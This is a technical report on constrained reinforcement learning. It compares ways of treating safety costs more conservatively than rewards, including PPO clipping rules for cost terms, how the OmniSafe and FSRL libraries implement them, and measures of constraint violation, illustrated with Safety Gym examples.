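# Should safety costs be optimized more conservatively than rewards in reinforcement learning?

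## What is being optimized, and what could "more conservatively" mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behavior to get more of it. Trial and error is a problem when errors do damage. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training and may hit someone working nearby. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events, and sets a limit on it. A designer can treat the reward and the cost by the same rule or be more cautious about the cost. Whether the extra caution helps depends on what form it takes, and researchers use "conservative" to mean at least four different things.

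### A robot, a goal and some hazards

This report's running example is a task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A small robot moves on a plane. It earns reward for approaching a goal and more for reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The robot can drive through circular hazards on the ground, but each time step with an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1000 steps and has a cost limit of 25, so the robot may make unsafe contact in up to one step in forty.

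A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule (here a neural network) that gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. With reward $r_t$ and cost $c_t$ at step $t$, each policy has two expected totals per episode:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big].$$

The *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is the problem of maximizing $J_R(\pi)$ subject to $J_C(\pi)\le d$, with $d=25$ for the robot. Many papers weight later steps by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The limit then applies to the discounted sum, so 25 no longer means 25 steps in a hazard.

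Totals are too coarse to learn from, so training uses finer quantities. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onward under $\pi$. The *action-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation given that the next action is $a$, and the *advantage* is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$. Cost has its own value and advantage, defined in the same way. Suppose a hazard lies between the robot and its goal. From there, its policy incurs 4 more units of cost on average, but 6 if the robot now drives straight ahead, so driving straight has a cost advantage of +2. Suppose it also has a reward advantage of +0.5. A positive advantage is desirable for reward but undesirable for cost, so a formula copied from one to the other without a change of sign can have the opposite effect.

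Nobody knows these values exactly, so another neural network, called a *critic*, estimates future reward from the robot's experience. A second critic estimates future cost, and both estimates contain errors.

When training proposes a new policy, it has only data from the old one. The *probability ratio* $\rho=\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$ corrects for the changed choice of actions. The *surrogate* is the advantage weighted by that ratio and averaged over the old data:

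$$L_C(\pi_{\text{new}})=\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho\,A_C^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\big].$$

Suppose the old policy drives straight half the time (cost advantage +2) and swerves half the time (−2). If the new policy drives straight with probability 0.6, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the surrogate for this one state is $0.5\cdot1.2\cdot2-0.5\cdot0.8\cdot2=0.4$, so each visit to the spot now adds about 0.4 to the cost. This estimate doesn't account for the different places the robot reaches by driving straight more often, perhaps among hazards that the old data hardly covered. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) therefore relies on the surrogate only for policies close to the old one.

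The last piece is the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda\ge0$, a weight on cost that rises during training while cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the OmniSafe software library, gives the combined advantage as $(A_R-\lambda A_C)/(1+\lambda)$. Driving straight at the hazard has $A_R=0.5$ and $A_C=2$, so at $\lambda=0.1$ the combined advantage is $0.3/1.1$ and training makes the action more likely. At $\lambda=0.5$ it is $-0.5/1.5$, and training makes the action less likely.

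### Why not charge a fixed price for hazards?

A designer could drop the limit and instead subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. OpenAI illustrates the problem with this approach using a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

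A designer can't work out beforehand which penalty coefficient will yield a cost of 25. The right coefficient depends on how the environment responds to actions, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the designer is assumed not to know this. A bad guess can have drastic consequences, as Achiam and colleagues found when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe region. With a coefficient of 1, the robot maximized reward but accumulated enormous cost. With a coefficient of 5, it kept cost down but never learned to earn any reward. The right coefficient can also change during training. Rewards grow as the robot gets better at its task, so *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) warns that a coefficient large enough for a skilled robot may lead an unskilled one to attend only to the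 constraint.

Even the correct fixed penalty weight on cost can fail to produce the best policy within a cost limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and every episode begins with a choice between a short route, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 50, and a long route, with a reward of 10 and no cost. The best policy within the limit takes the short route half the time, for an expected reward of 15 and an expected cost of 25. But the penalized objective favors always taking the short route if the weight is below 0.2, and always taking the long route if it is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, every mixture of the two scores 10, so the objective doesn't favor an even split. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar failure for the problem of minimizing $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit: no fixed weight makes the constrained solution the minimum of the penalized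 objective. They also tried 20 weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, on a classification task with a required average prediction of 70 percent. None came within a percentage point of the target, whereas a multiplier adjusted during training did so for 15 of the 20 learning rates on the same grid.

A fixed penalty still has the advantage of giving the designer a single objective that ordinary training software can handle, with no multiplier to oscillate or diverge. Ramirez and colleagues accept that it is the more natural choice for a preference without a clear threshold. It also keeps discouraging hazards when the cost is already below the limit. Under the constraint, a policy with a cost of 4 ranks no higher than one with a cost of 24 and the same reward, whereas a fixed penalty gives credit for every avoided step in a hazard.

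Ray and colleagues defend the cutoff by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost brings no useful gain in safety. This is plausible for wear on a joint but much less so for collisions with people. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues against positive limits because they mix the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm, and calls for zero cost instead. A separate limit works best when its value comes from outside the training run, such as from a regulation or a damage budget. Safety Gym's limit of 25 does not, and Ray and colleagues call the threshold a human-selected hyperparameter. Neither a limit nor a penalty protects against a harm that the cost function fails to count.

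### Violations at the end, along the way, and in one episode

The CMDP constrains expected cost, so a policy that satisfies the constraint can still have episodes with very high costs. The best policy at the fork, for example, incurs a cost of 50 in half of its episodes. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes this as a purely statistical guarantee, which does not forbid individual violations.

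The definition also does not specify which policies must comply. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes *safe exploration*, where the limit holds throughout training, from *safe convergence*, where only the final policy has to meet it, and notes that researchers often conflate the two. A robot that learns on a factory floor has to meet the limit throughout training, but safe convergence may be enough for one that learns in a simulator. *SB-TRPO* aims only for safe convergence and treats violations during training as out of scope.

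Three invented training runs show how much the measures can differ. Each has six episodes and a cost limit of 25. In two of them, the late learner and the oscillator, the policy changes after every episode, and each policy has the same cost every time it runs. In the third, the gambler, the policy never changes. Its cost is 0 with probability 5/6 and 120 with probability 1/6, so its expected cost is 20.

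| Run | Episode costs | Expected cost of final policy | Average cost in training | Summed excess of the policies over 25 | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late learner | 60, 50, 40, 25, 20, 15 | 15 | 35 | 75 | 60 |
| Oscillator | 0, 50, 0, 50, 0, 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| Gambler | 0, 0, 120, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 120 |

The late learner ends with the safest policy but has the worst average cost. The oscillator meets the limit on average but exceeds it in every other episode, including the last. The gambler passes every test of expected cost but has by far the worst single episode.

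Published measures share these weaknesses. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its total number of steps. A limit of 25 in 1000 steps corresponds to a rate of 0.025, which is exactly the oscillator's rate. They acknowledge the problem with oscillation but prefer the cost rate because it corresponds directly to the number of unsafe events. Theorists face the same problem when they sum violations over policies. If $J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the violation of the $k$-th policy, one can add the signed violations or only their positive parts $[J_C(\pi_k)-d]_+$. The signed sum allows what *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls "error cancellations", and it is zero for the oscillator.

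Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observe in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the existing guarantees for efficient methods with a moving multiplier all concerned the signed sum, and that such methods do oscillate in practice. The signed sum lets overly cautious episodes cancel out violations, although careful driving in one episode does not undo a crash in another. They then proved a guarantee on the positive parts for a modified method, though only for problems with finitely many states and actions. Claims of "zero violation" therefore need a close look. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) obtains zero violation only for the average over all policies, which a method that oscillates between unsafe and overly safe policies can also satisfy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a stronger guarantee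 of a different kind. With high probability, every policy after an initial estimation phase is safe, and the total violation does not grow with the length of training, but people may still be exposed to violations during the estimation phase.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) report three newer measures in *CSPO*: how often training epochs exceed the cost limit, how many epochs pass before the cost is back under it, and how much reward remains after the recovery. They measure the frequency only after the first 30 percent of training, so it would exclude the worst part of the late learner's record.

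### Four meanings of "more conservative"

One meaning is *smaller policy steps*. The designer limits how far each update can move the policy, either by clipping the probability ratio or with a trust region, a set of policies close enough to the old one for the surrogates to be reliable. This guards against a single bad update but does not correct a policy that is already unsafe.

"More conservatively" could also mean *biasing cost estimates toward harm*. If the cost critic may be wrong, training can use a deliberately high estimate. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) uses "conservative" in this sense, for a critic that estimates the probability of failure and restricts the robot accordingly. This bias does not help much while the critic's estimates are poor. Failures still occurred with the permitted probability set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early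 in training.

A designer can also impose *a stricter constraint*, such as training the robot to a limit of 20 when the real limit is 25. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* uses "conservative constraint" for this kind of margin. This can have the same effect as a biased estimate, since a critic that always overestimates the cost by 5 turns a limit of 25 into a limit of 20. The two differ when the bias varies from place to place, for instance when it is larger where the robot has less experience. Achiam and colleagues do something in between by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost of each step, which tightens the constraint most where danger is near.

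The fourth meaning is *priority for cost* when the two objectives conflict. If no policy reachable in one update satisfies the cost limit, Achiam and colleagues' method ignores reward and takes a step to lower cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends this idea to a method that also constrains the high-cost tail of the cost distribution. When no update can satisfy the constraints, the method first lowers the average cost, then the tail, and only then returns to increasing reward.

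These can work against each other, most plainly in the case of step size and priority. Let $\delta$ be the permitted distance between the old policy and the new, $b$ the gradient of cost in the policy's parameters, and $H$ the matrix that measures distance. The pure cost-reducing step of Achiam and colleagues is

$$\Delta\theta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

and multiplying it by $b$ gives a predicted fall in cost of $\sqrt{2\delta\,b^\top H^{-1}b}$. The fall grows with the square root of $\delta$. Suppose the robot's policy has a cost of 60 and each such step takes off 7. Five steps bring it to 25, and the excess over the limit along the way adds up to 105. With $\delta$ cut to a quarter, each step takes off 3.5, the return takes ten steps, and the excess adds up to 192.5. The arithmetic assumes that the prediction holds, and a larger step is more likely to break it.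 Still, the limit on step size, which makes each update safer, has here nearly doubled the harm done on the way back. Nothing forces a designer to use one $\delta$ for both directions: small steps where cost may rise and larger ones where it is falling would be conservative in both senses.

Belouadah and colleagues report results consistent with this. Their method makes smaller corrections where cost responds steeply to the policy's parameters, to avoid overshooting. On a simulated humanoid, recovery took an average of 6.17 epochs from steep regions and 2.33 from flat ones; on a simulated cheetah, it took 7.45 and 4.19. Steep regions may be harder to leave for other reasons, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of caution. They also use "conservative" to describe opposite problems: "excessive conservatism" when a multiplier grows too large and suppresses cost too hard, and "conservative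 safety recovery" when a weak correction leaves cost above the limit for longer.

Other pairs also conflict. If a cost critic reads 8 too high, a policy with a true cost of 20 looks like a violation, and a priority rule then needlessly stops the pursuit of goals. Tightening the limit to 20 doesn't change the gambler, which still has a cost of 120 in the bad episode. The same problem arises in the statistics of safety testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, notes that the most cautious prior assumption depends on the measure of interest, such as confidence in a bound on the failure rate or the chance of no failure at all, and that no single assumption is the worst case for every measure.

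### Two meanings of "symmetric"

Treating reward and cost symmetrically can mean applying the same formula to both or protecting both equally against harmful error. A method usually can't do both, because the harmful errors are overestimates of reward and underestimates of cost.

Suppose two critics estimate a policy's value as 18 and 24. If they are estimating reward, the cautious choice is the lower figure. If they are estimating cost, using the lower figure would be reckless, and the cautious choice is 24. Taking the minimum for reward and the maximum for cost therefore applies the same caution to both, even though the formulas differ. Belouadah and colleagues do this with their clipped surrogates and call the two analogous.

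Protecting cost and reward estimates equally against error may still protect cost too little. An error of 3 in estimated reward loses a few points of reward at worst, roughly in proportion to the error. An error of 3 in estimated cost is harmless when the true cost is 15, but breaks the limit when the estimate is 24 and the true cost is 27. When more reward is available for more cost, the best policy lies on the limit, so training pushes policies toward the region where such errors matter.

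## Does clipping an update treat reward and cost alike?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) discourages large policy changes during training by clipping the probability ratio. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for reward alone. Anyone who adds a cost must decide how to clip that too, and papers and software libraries do so in four ways. The four rules produce the same first small step in every update, but a few steps later one rule can raise an action's probability while another lowers it.

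### What clipping does to a reward update

PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect a batch of experience and taking many small gradient steps on that batch. Before the first step, the new policy is the same as the old one, so every probability ratio $\rho$ is 1. As the steps accumulate, the ratios drift from 1 and the surrogate $\rho A$ becomes less reliable. The surrogate does not stop this drift. For an action with an advantage of +1, the surrogate is $\rho$, so training could keep raising the action's probability based on a few old observations.

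Let $\bar\rho$ be the clipped ratio. It equals $\rho$ inside the band from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ and the nearest edge of the band outside it. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon=0.2$, which gives a band of 0.8 to 1.2. For each sampled action, PPO takes

$$\min(\rho A,\ \bar\rho A)$$

and maximizes the average over the batch.

For a good action with $A=1$, a ratio of 1.25 gives candidates of 1.25 and 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. The minimum stays at 1.2 however far the ratio rises, so the gradient is zero and the objective no longer rewards making the action more likely. At a ratio of 0.75, the candidates are 0.75 and 0.8, and the minimum is the unclipped 0.75. Clipping leaves the gradient unchanged here, so it still favors raising the probability of a good action that has become less likely.

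For a bad action, with $A=-1$, the flat side is the other one. At 0.75 the candidates are −0.75 and −0.8. The minimum is −0.8, and training has no reason to suppress the action further. At 1.25 they are −1.25 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.25, which still falls as the ratio rises, so the push downward remains. Both cases fit in one formula:

$$\min(\rho A,\bar\rho A)=\begin{cases}A\,\min(\rho,\,1+\epsilon)&\text{if }A>0,\\[2pt] A\,\max(\rho,\,1-\epsilon)&\text{if }A<0.\end{cases}$$

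Taking the minimum makes the rule cautious. With $\bar\rho A$ alone, the objective would be flat on both sides of the band, and a good action whose ratio had fallen to 0.75 would get no correction. Schulman and colleagues call the result a pessimistic bound because it never exceeds the unclipped surrogate. Outside the band, the ratio's change from 1 counts only if it makes the objective worse.

PPO's clipped objective is pessimistic relative to the unclipped surrogate objective, not relative to the policy's true performance. If the critic estimates a harmful action's advantage with the wrong sign, PPO makes that action more likely until the probability ratio reaches the edge of the clipping range, whether or not the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms.

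Clipping also removes only the incentive to push a ratio outside the band. The ratio can still leave the band through updates for other actions, since one network computes all the probabilities. Suppose the network outputs an average steering angle for the robot. Making a turn of 5 degrees more likely also makes a turn of 4 degrees more likely, even if the 4-degree turn grazes a hazard. Ratios of 1.25 therefore occur for actions that the updates were never meant to encourage, so it matters a good deal on which side of the band clipping preserves the corrective gradient.

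### Why cost needs the maximum

The cautious estimate of a cost is the higher one, so the counterpart of PPO's rule is

$$\max(\rho A_C,\bar\rho A_C)=\begin{cases}A_C\,\max(\rho,\,1-\epsilon)&\text{if }A_C>0,\\[2pt] A_C\,\min(\rho,\,1+\epsilon)&\text{if }A_C<0.\end{cases}$$

Lowering cost is the same as raising its negative, so PPO's formula also works for cost, with $-A_C$ as the advantage. Moving the minus sign outside the minimum turns it into a maximum, so $\min(-\rho A_C,-\bar\rho A_C)$ equals $-\max(\rho A_C,\bar\rho A_C)$.

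Suppose again that the robot drives straight at a hazard half the time (cost advantage +2) and swerves half the time (−2). Some gradient steps lower the probability of driving straight to 0.375, so the ratios are 0.75 and 1.25. The unclipped surrogate predicts that cost falls by 0.5 per visit:

$$0.5\cdot0.75\cdot2-0.5\cdot1.25\cdot2=-0.5.$$

With the maximum, the two ratios count as 0.8 and 1.2, and the predicted fall is only 0.4. If the steps instead raise the probability of driving straight to 0.625, the unclipped surrogate predicts a rise of 0.5, and the maximum keeps all of it. So the maximum counts a predicted improvement only up to the edge of the band, but counts a predicted deterioration in full. The minimum, which gives a pessimistic estimate of reward, gives an optimistic estimate of cost, because it keeps the whole fall of 0.5 but reduces the rise to 0.4.

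### Four rules for the same action

The rules below are all quantities to be maximized, written for a single sampled action.

Clipping once means combining the reward and cost advantages first and treating the result as an ordinary PPO advantage:

$$\min(\rho A,\bar\rho A),\qquad A=A_R-\lambda A_C.$$

OmniSafe does this in its version of PPO-Lagrangian, the plain combination of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The code also divides the combined advantage by $1+\lambda$ to keep a large multiplier from inflating the whole update. This shrinks every advantage by the same factor, so it doesn't change the update's direction. The code inherits everything else from the library's PPO class.

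The minimum-maximum rule clips each signal in its own cautious direction:

$$\min(\rho A_R,\bar\rho A_R)-\lambda\max(\rho A_C,\bar\rho A_C).$$

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses this pair of clipped formulas for reward and cost in its P3O method, which applies a penalty only when the estimated cost is over the limit. *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formulas and describes both as pessimistic bounds on the unclipped objectives. Belouadah and colleagues also use the pair, but add a correction when cost is over the limit.

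A designer can also clip the reward and leave the cost alone:

$$\min(\rho A_R,\bar\rho A_R)-\lambda\rho A_C.$$

FSRL, another software library for safe reinforcement learning, has this rule in its own PPO-Lagrangian, and OmniSafe has it in its code for P3O.

The double minimum applies PPO's reward formula to both signals:

$$\min(\rho A_R,\bar\rho A_R)-\lambda\min(\rho A_C,\bar\rho A_C).$$

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives this rule for training a language model with one score for helpfulness and another for harm.

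The table covers an action that brings some reward at a greater cost, with $A_R=1$, $A_C=2$ and $\lambda=1$. It shows the slope of the objective with respect to the action's ratio $\rho$, before any division by $1+\lambda$. When the slope is negative, the update makes the action less likely.

| Rule | Used in | Push at ratio 1 | Push at 1.25 | Push at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip once | OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian | −1 | −1 | 0 |
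| Minimum for reward, maximum for cost | P3O paper, CSPO | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Clip reward only | FSRL's PPO-Lagrangian, OmniSafe's P3O | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Minimum for both | Safe RLHF paper | −1 | 0 | −1 |

At a ratio of 1, no clipping is active. The reward contributes +1 and the cost −2, so all four rules give −1. The rules agree at this ratio for any action, because the clipped and unclipped surrogates have the same slope where the new policy equals the old one. If training took only one gradient step per batch, the choice of rule would make no difference.

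With a single clip applied to the combined advantage of −1, PPO treats the action like any other bad action. The push of −1 still applies at a probability ratio of 1.25, where the action has become more likely than it should be. At a ratio of 0.75, the action has already lost a quarter of its probability, so clipping removes the push.

When the objective takes the minimum for reward and the maximum for cost, the reward term contributes nothing at a ratio of 1.25 because it is past its upper clipping edge. The cost term still contributes −2, so the correction is twice as strong as with a single clip. At 0.75, the cost term is flat and the reward term contributes +1, so training makes the costly action more likely again. The objective peaks at exactly 0.8, and steps from either side move the ratio back toward that value.

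That +1 follows from caution about the size of the step, though it looks like a mistake in a rule meant for safety. Because the data is old, the rule gives no credit for cost reductions beyond the band, but it still counts the lost reward. The effect is easier to see with a multiplier of 0.5, because reward and weighted cost then cancel exactly and clipping once gives no push at any ratio. The minimum-maximum rule still gives −1 at 1.25 and +1 at 0.75, which pushes the policy back toward where it was.

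*Clipping only the reward* gives the same push as the previous rule above the band, −2. Below the band, the cost term still contributes −2, so the total is $1-2=-1$ and training continues to suppress the action. Of the cautious rules, this one removes a costly action fastest and relies most on old data to do so.

If the minimum is used for both reward and cost, the reward term is flat at 1.25, as it should be. The cost term, $2\min(\rho,1.2)$, is also flat, so the push is zero. The action has become 25 percent more likely and its cost outweighs its reward, but its own term does not push its probability back down. At 0.75, where a brake on large steps would apply, the cost term is fully active and the push is −1. The rule therefore clips the cost when the change is harmful and needs correcting, rather than when the change looks beneficial and needs restraining.

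The same fault appears in reverse for an action that gives up reward to avoid a hazard, with $A_R=-1$ and $A_C=-2$. If drift has lowered the action's probability ratio to 0.75, the double minimum has zero gradient and does not raise the ratio again. Clipping once gives a gradient of +1, and the other two give +2.

### How the rules rank in caution

One inequality accounts for most of the table. The sum of two minima is never larger than the minimum of the two sums, so for every action and every ratio

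$$\text{minimum-maximum}\ \le\ \text{clip once}\ \le\ \text{unclipped}.$$

Clipping reward and cost separately gives a more pessimistic estimate than clipping their combination once, if the rule takes the minimum for reward and the maximum for cost. For the costly action at a ratio of 1.25, the unclipped objective is $1.25-2.5=-1.25$. Clipping once also gives $-1.25$, while this minimum-maximum rule gives $1.2-2.5=-1.3$. The double minimum, which takes the minimum for both, gives $1.2-2.4=-1.2$. This is above the unclipped value, so it is not a pessimistic bound on the combined objective.

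Clipping the combined term gives the same result as clipping reward and cost separately whenever both signals push an action's probability in the same direction. If an action brings reward and avoids cost, both terms go flat above a probability ratio of 1.2. If it loses reward and adds cost, both go flat below 0.8. The two rules differ only for actions that trade reward against cost, which are the actions a cost limit is meant to control.

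Clipping only the reward is the same as using the minimum-maximum rule with an infinitely wide band for cost. A designer could instead choose a finite cost band that is wider than the reward band, such as 0.5 to 1.5 for cost and 0.8 to 1.2 for reward. The costly action would then get a push of −1 at a ratio of 0.75, as with unclipped cost, but the push from cost would end at 0.5.

Which of the three sound rules is most conservative depends on whether the danger is too large a step or too slow a recovery. Separate clipping restrains the policy most. Unclipped cost gives the strongest sustained pressure against a costly action, which is closer to giving cost priority, but it can push too hard toward actions that seem safe. The step in the network's parameters is proportional to the slope times $\rho$. For a costly action, the step shrinks as the action becomes rare, so the suppression slows.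 For an action with a cost advantage of −2, such as standing still next to a hazard, the step from cost is proportional to $2\rho$ and grows as the action becomes more likely. At a ratio of 3, it is three times its initial size. A few poor estimates of what is safe could therefore move the policy a long way toward doing nothing.

FSRL limits this by stopping the update when the new policy moves too far from the old one. It estimates the difference between their action distributions using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and stops if the average exceeds 1.5 times a target, which is 0.02 by default. But FSRL checks this only after a full pass through the batch, and the average can stay small even when the ratio for one rare action is large. Belouadah and colleagues clip the cost and also use KL divergence to decide when to stop an update.

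### How much damage can the double minimum do?

The double minimum matters less than the zero in the table suggests, at least in one update. After PPO finishes a batch, the new policy becomes the old one and all ratios return to 1. Suppose the robot drove straight at the hazard with probability 0.4, and drift raised this to 0.5. The double minimum gives no corrective push for the rest of that update. In the next batch, the action starts again at a ratio of 1 and gets a corrective push of −1.

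But the higher probability is now the baseline. If the same drift recurs, the next update takes it from 0.5 to 0.625, and the correction disappears once the probability passes 0.6. Under the minimum-maximum rule, the remaining steps of the first update would already have pushed it back with twice the usual force. The double minimum should therefore matter most when training takes many steps per batch, when neighboring actions have very different costs, and when the band is narrow. Dai, Pan and colleagues use $\epsilon=0.1$, so the cost term would stop pushing down a harmful word's probability once it had risen a tenth above its baseline.

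The error is easy to overlook in the way they print it. Their losses are quantities to be minimized:

$$\mathcal L_R=-\mathbb E\big[\min(\rho\hat A_R,\bar\rho\hat A_R)\big],\qquad \mathcal L_C=-\mathbb E\big[\min(\rho\hat A_C,\bar\rho\hat A_C)\big],$$

$$\mathcal L=\frac{\mathcal L_R-\lambda\,\mathcal L_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

The hats mark estimates. The minus sign inside $\mathcal L_C$ cancels the one in front of $\lambda$, so training lowers the expected minimum of the cost terms. The overall direction is correct, as is the gradient at a ratio of 1. The only error is using the minimum instead of the maximum, which a reader would miss by checking the signs but not the behavior outside the band. It may just be a mistake made in copying the line for reward.

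In another part of the same design, Dai, Pan and colleagues did adapt the formula for cost. Language-model training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They give half of it to each signal, with opposite signs. If $k$ is the log-ratio term that falls as a word becomes likelier than in the starting model, and $\beta$ is its weight, the adjusted signals are $\hat r=r+\tfrac{\beta}{2}k$ and $\hat c=c-\tfrac{\beta}{2}k$. Combining them gives

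$$\frac{\hat r-\lambda\hat c}{1+\lambda}=\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,k.$$

The penalty for drift keeps the same total strength whatever the multiplier $\lambda$ is, because the reward and cost signals share it. If the reward signal carried all of it, a multiplier of 3 would cut the penalty to a quarter of its strength. The cost signal's share is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or three quarters at $\lambda=3$. When the double minimum makes the cost term flat, that share of the penalty no longer limits drift.

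### The same name, different rules

Software does not always match the published formula it is named after, and P3O is the clearest case. Zhang and colleagues state that they clip the ratio in both the reward and cost terms, and their cost equation contains the maximum. OmniSafe's implementation cites their paper but multiplies the unclipped ratio by the cost advantage. At a ratio of 0.75, the paper's rule gives +1 for the action in the table, which makes this costly action more likely, while OmniSafe's gives −1, which makes it less likely.

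There is a second difference, in the test that turns the penalty on. In the paper, the penalty is active when

$$\mathbb E\big[\max(\rho A_C,\bar\rho A_C)\big]+(1-\gamma)\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)>0,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy that collected the data. OmniSafe adds the full excess $J_C-d$, without the factor $1-\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that makes the excess count a hundred times as much relative to the predicted change.

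Suppose the measured cost is 24, the limit is 25, and the surrogate predicts an average rise of 0.05. The paper's test gives $0.05-0.01=0.04$, so the penalty turns on before the cost exceeds the limit. OmniSafe's test gives $0.05-1=-0.95$, so the penalty stays off. If the measured cost is instead 26 and the predicted change is −0.05, the paper's test gives −0.04 and turns the penalty off because the predicted drop is large enough. OmniSafe's test gives +0.95 and keeps it on. Near the limit, the paper's test depends mostly on the predicted change and OmniSafe's mostly on the last measured cost, so the paper's test is more cautious just below the limit and OmniSafe's is more cautious just above it.

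Zhang and colleagues ran their own experiments on the code released with Safety Gym, which is separate from OmniSafe. A result for "P3O" may therefore refer to either of two rules, depending on which code produced it.

"PPO-Lagrangian" also refers to different algorithms in different libraries. OmniSafe's version combines the reward and cost advantages and clips once, while FSRL's clips only the reward term. A comparison against one version may therefore not hold for the other.

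FSRL's default settings also rescale the advantages before any clipping. For each batch, the code subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, separately for reward and for cost. Suppose four sampled actions have cost advantages of −2, −2, −2 and 6, and reward advantages of −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75. The cost advantages are eight times as large, but after rescaling both sets become −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. At $\lambda=1$, the reward and cost advantages then cancel exactly.

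This treats reward and cost symmetrically, so only the multiplier gives priority to safety. Zhang and colleagues use a similar normalization and report that one fixed penalty factor then works well across different tasks. But when hazards become rare, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies whatever variation is left in the cost estimates, including noise. Subtracting the mean can also change the sign of an advantage, and that sign determines which side of the clipping band is flat.

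"Clip-higher", which *DAPO* (2025) introduced for training language models, is a different asymmetry. It raises only the upper edge of the band, so that unlikely words can gain probability faster. Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025) use a band of 0.78 to 1.28 in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves the upper edge during training. Both treat raising a probability differently from lowering it, but they use a single reward advantage with no separate cost.

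### What the experiments can and cannot settle

Clipping has a large measured effect on reward. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of their objective on seven simulated robots, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The unclipped surrogate averaged −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one robot, a running cheetah. Clipping with $\epsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82. A narrower clipping range of 0.1 gave 0.76 and a wider one of 0.3 gave 0.70, so whether the objective was clipped mattered far more than the exact width of the range.

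The earlier experiment is a reason to test whether leaving cost unclipped is dangerous, but it doesn't settle the question. The unclipped surrogate was its only objective, and nothing else limited how far the policy could move. In FSRL, the reward term is still clipped, and the KL check limits the update as a whole.

*Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (Markowitz and Staley, 2023) comes closer to the question by making PPO's objective more pessimistic and testing it under a cost constraint. It replaces the probability ratio $\rho$ with the logarithm of the new policy's probability, and clips that equivalently. Within the clipping range, this divides PPO's gradient by $\rho$. After a few steps, the ratio is usually above 1 for good actions and below 1 for bad ones. At a ratio of 1.1 and an advantage of +1, the coefficient on the gradient of the log-probability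 falls from 1.1 to 1. At 0.9 and an advantage of −1, its size rises from 0.9 to 1. The new objective therefore moves the policy a little more slowly toward actions that look good and a little faster away from those that look bad.

The constrained test used the Safety Gym tasks with the most obstacles. Each cost target was half the cost an unconstrained robot incurred, and the weight on cost was learned during training. With five runs per setting, the paper's objective earned more reward than standard PPO, while cost fell to the target at about the same rate. Policies trained with this objective also stayed more random in unconstrained runs, which fits the explanation that committing more slowly to apparently good actions leaves more room for exploration.

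In this test, extra pessimism increased reward, but the robots did not reach the cost target sooner. This is evidence against assuming that a more pessimistic objective is automatically safer. Markowitz and Staley changed the whole objective, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of making only the cost term more pessimistic.

None of these papers varies the clipping of cost alone. Comparisons between complete methods can't isolate its effect, because methods with the same clipping rule differ widely in their results. Dai, Ji and colleagues tested their method against P3O, whose paper prints the same minimum and maximum in its clipping rule. On Safety Gym's goal task with the small robot and a cost limit of 25, their method had a reward of 23.6 and a cost of 24.3, while P3O had a reward of 18.4 and a cost of 21.8. The 95 percent intervals on those costs were about ±20 and ±30 respectively,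 wider than most differences one would hope to detect.

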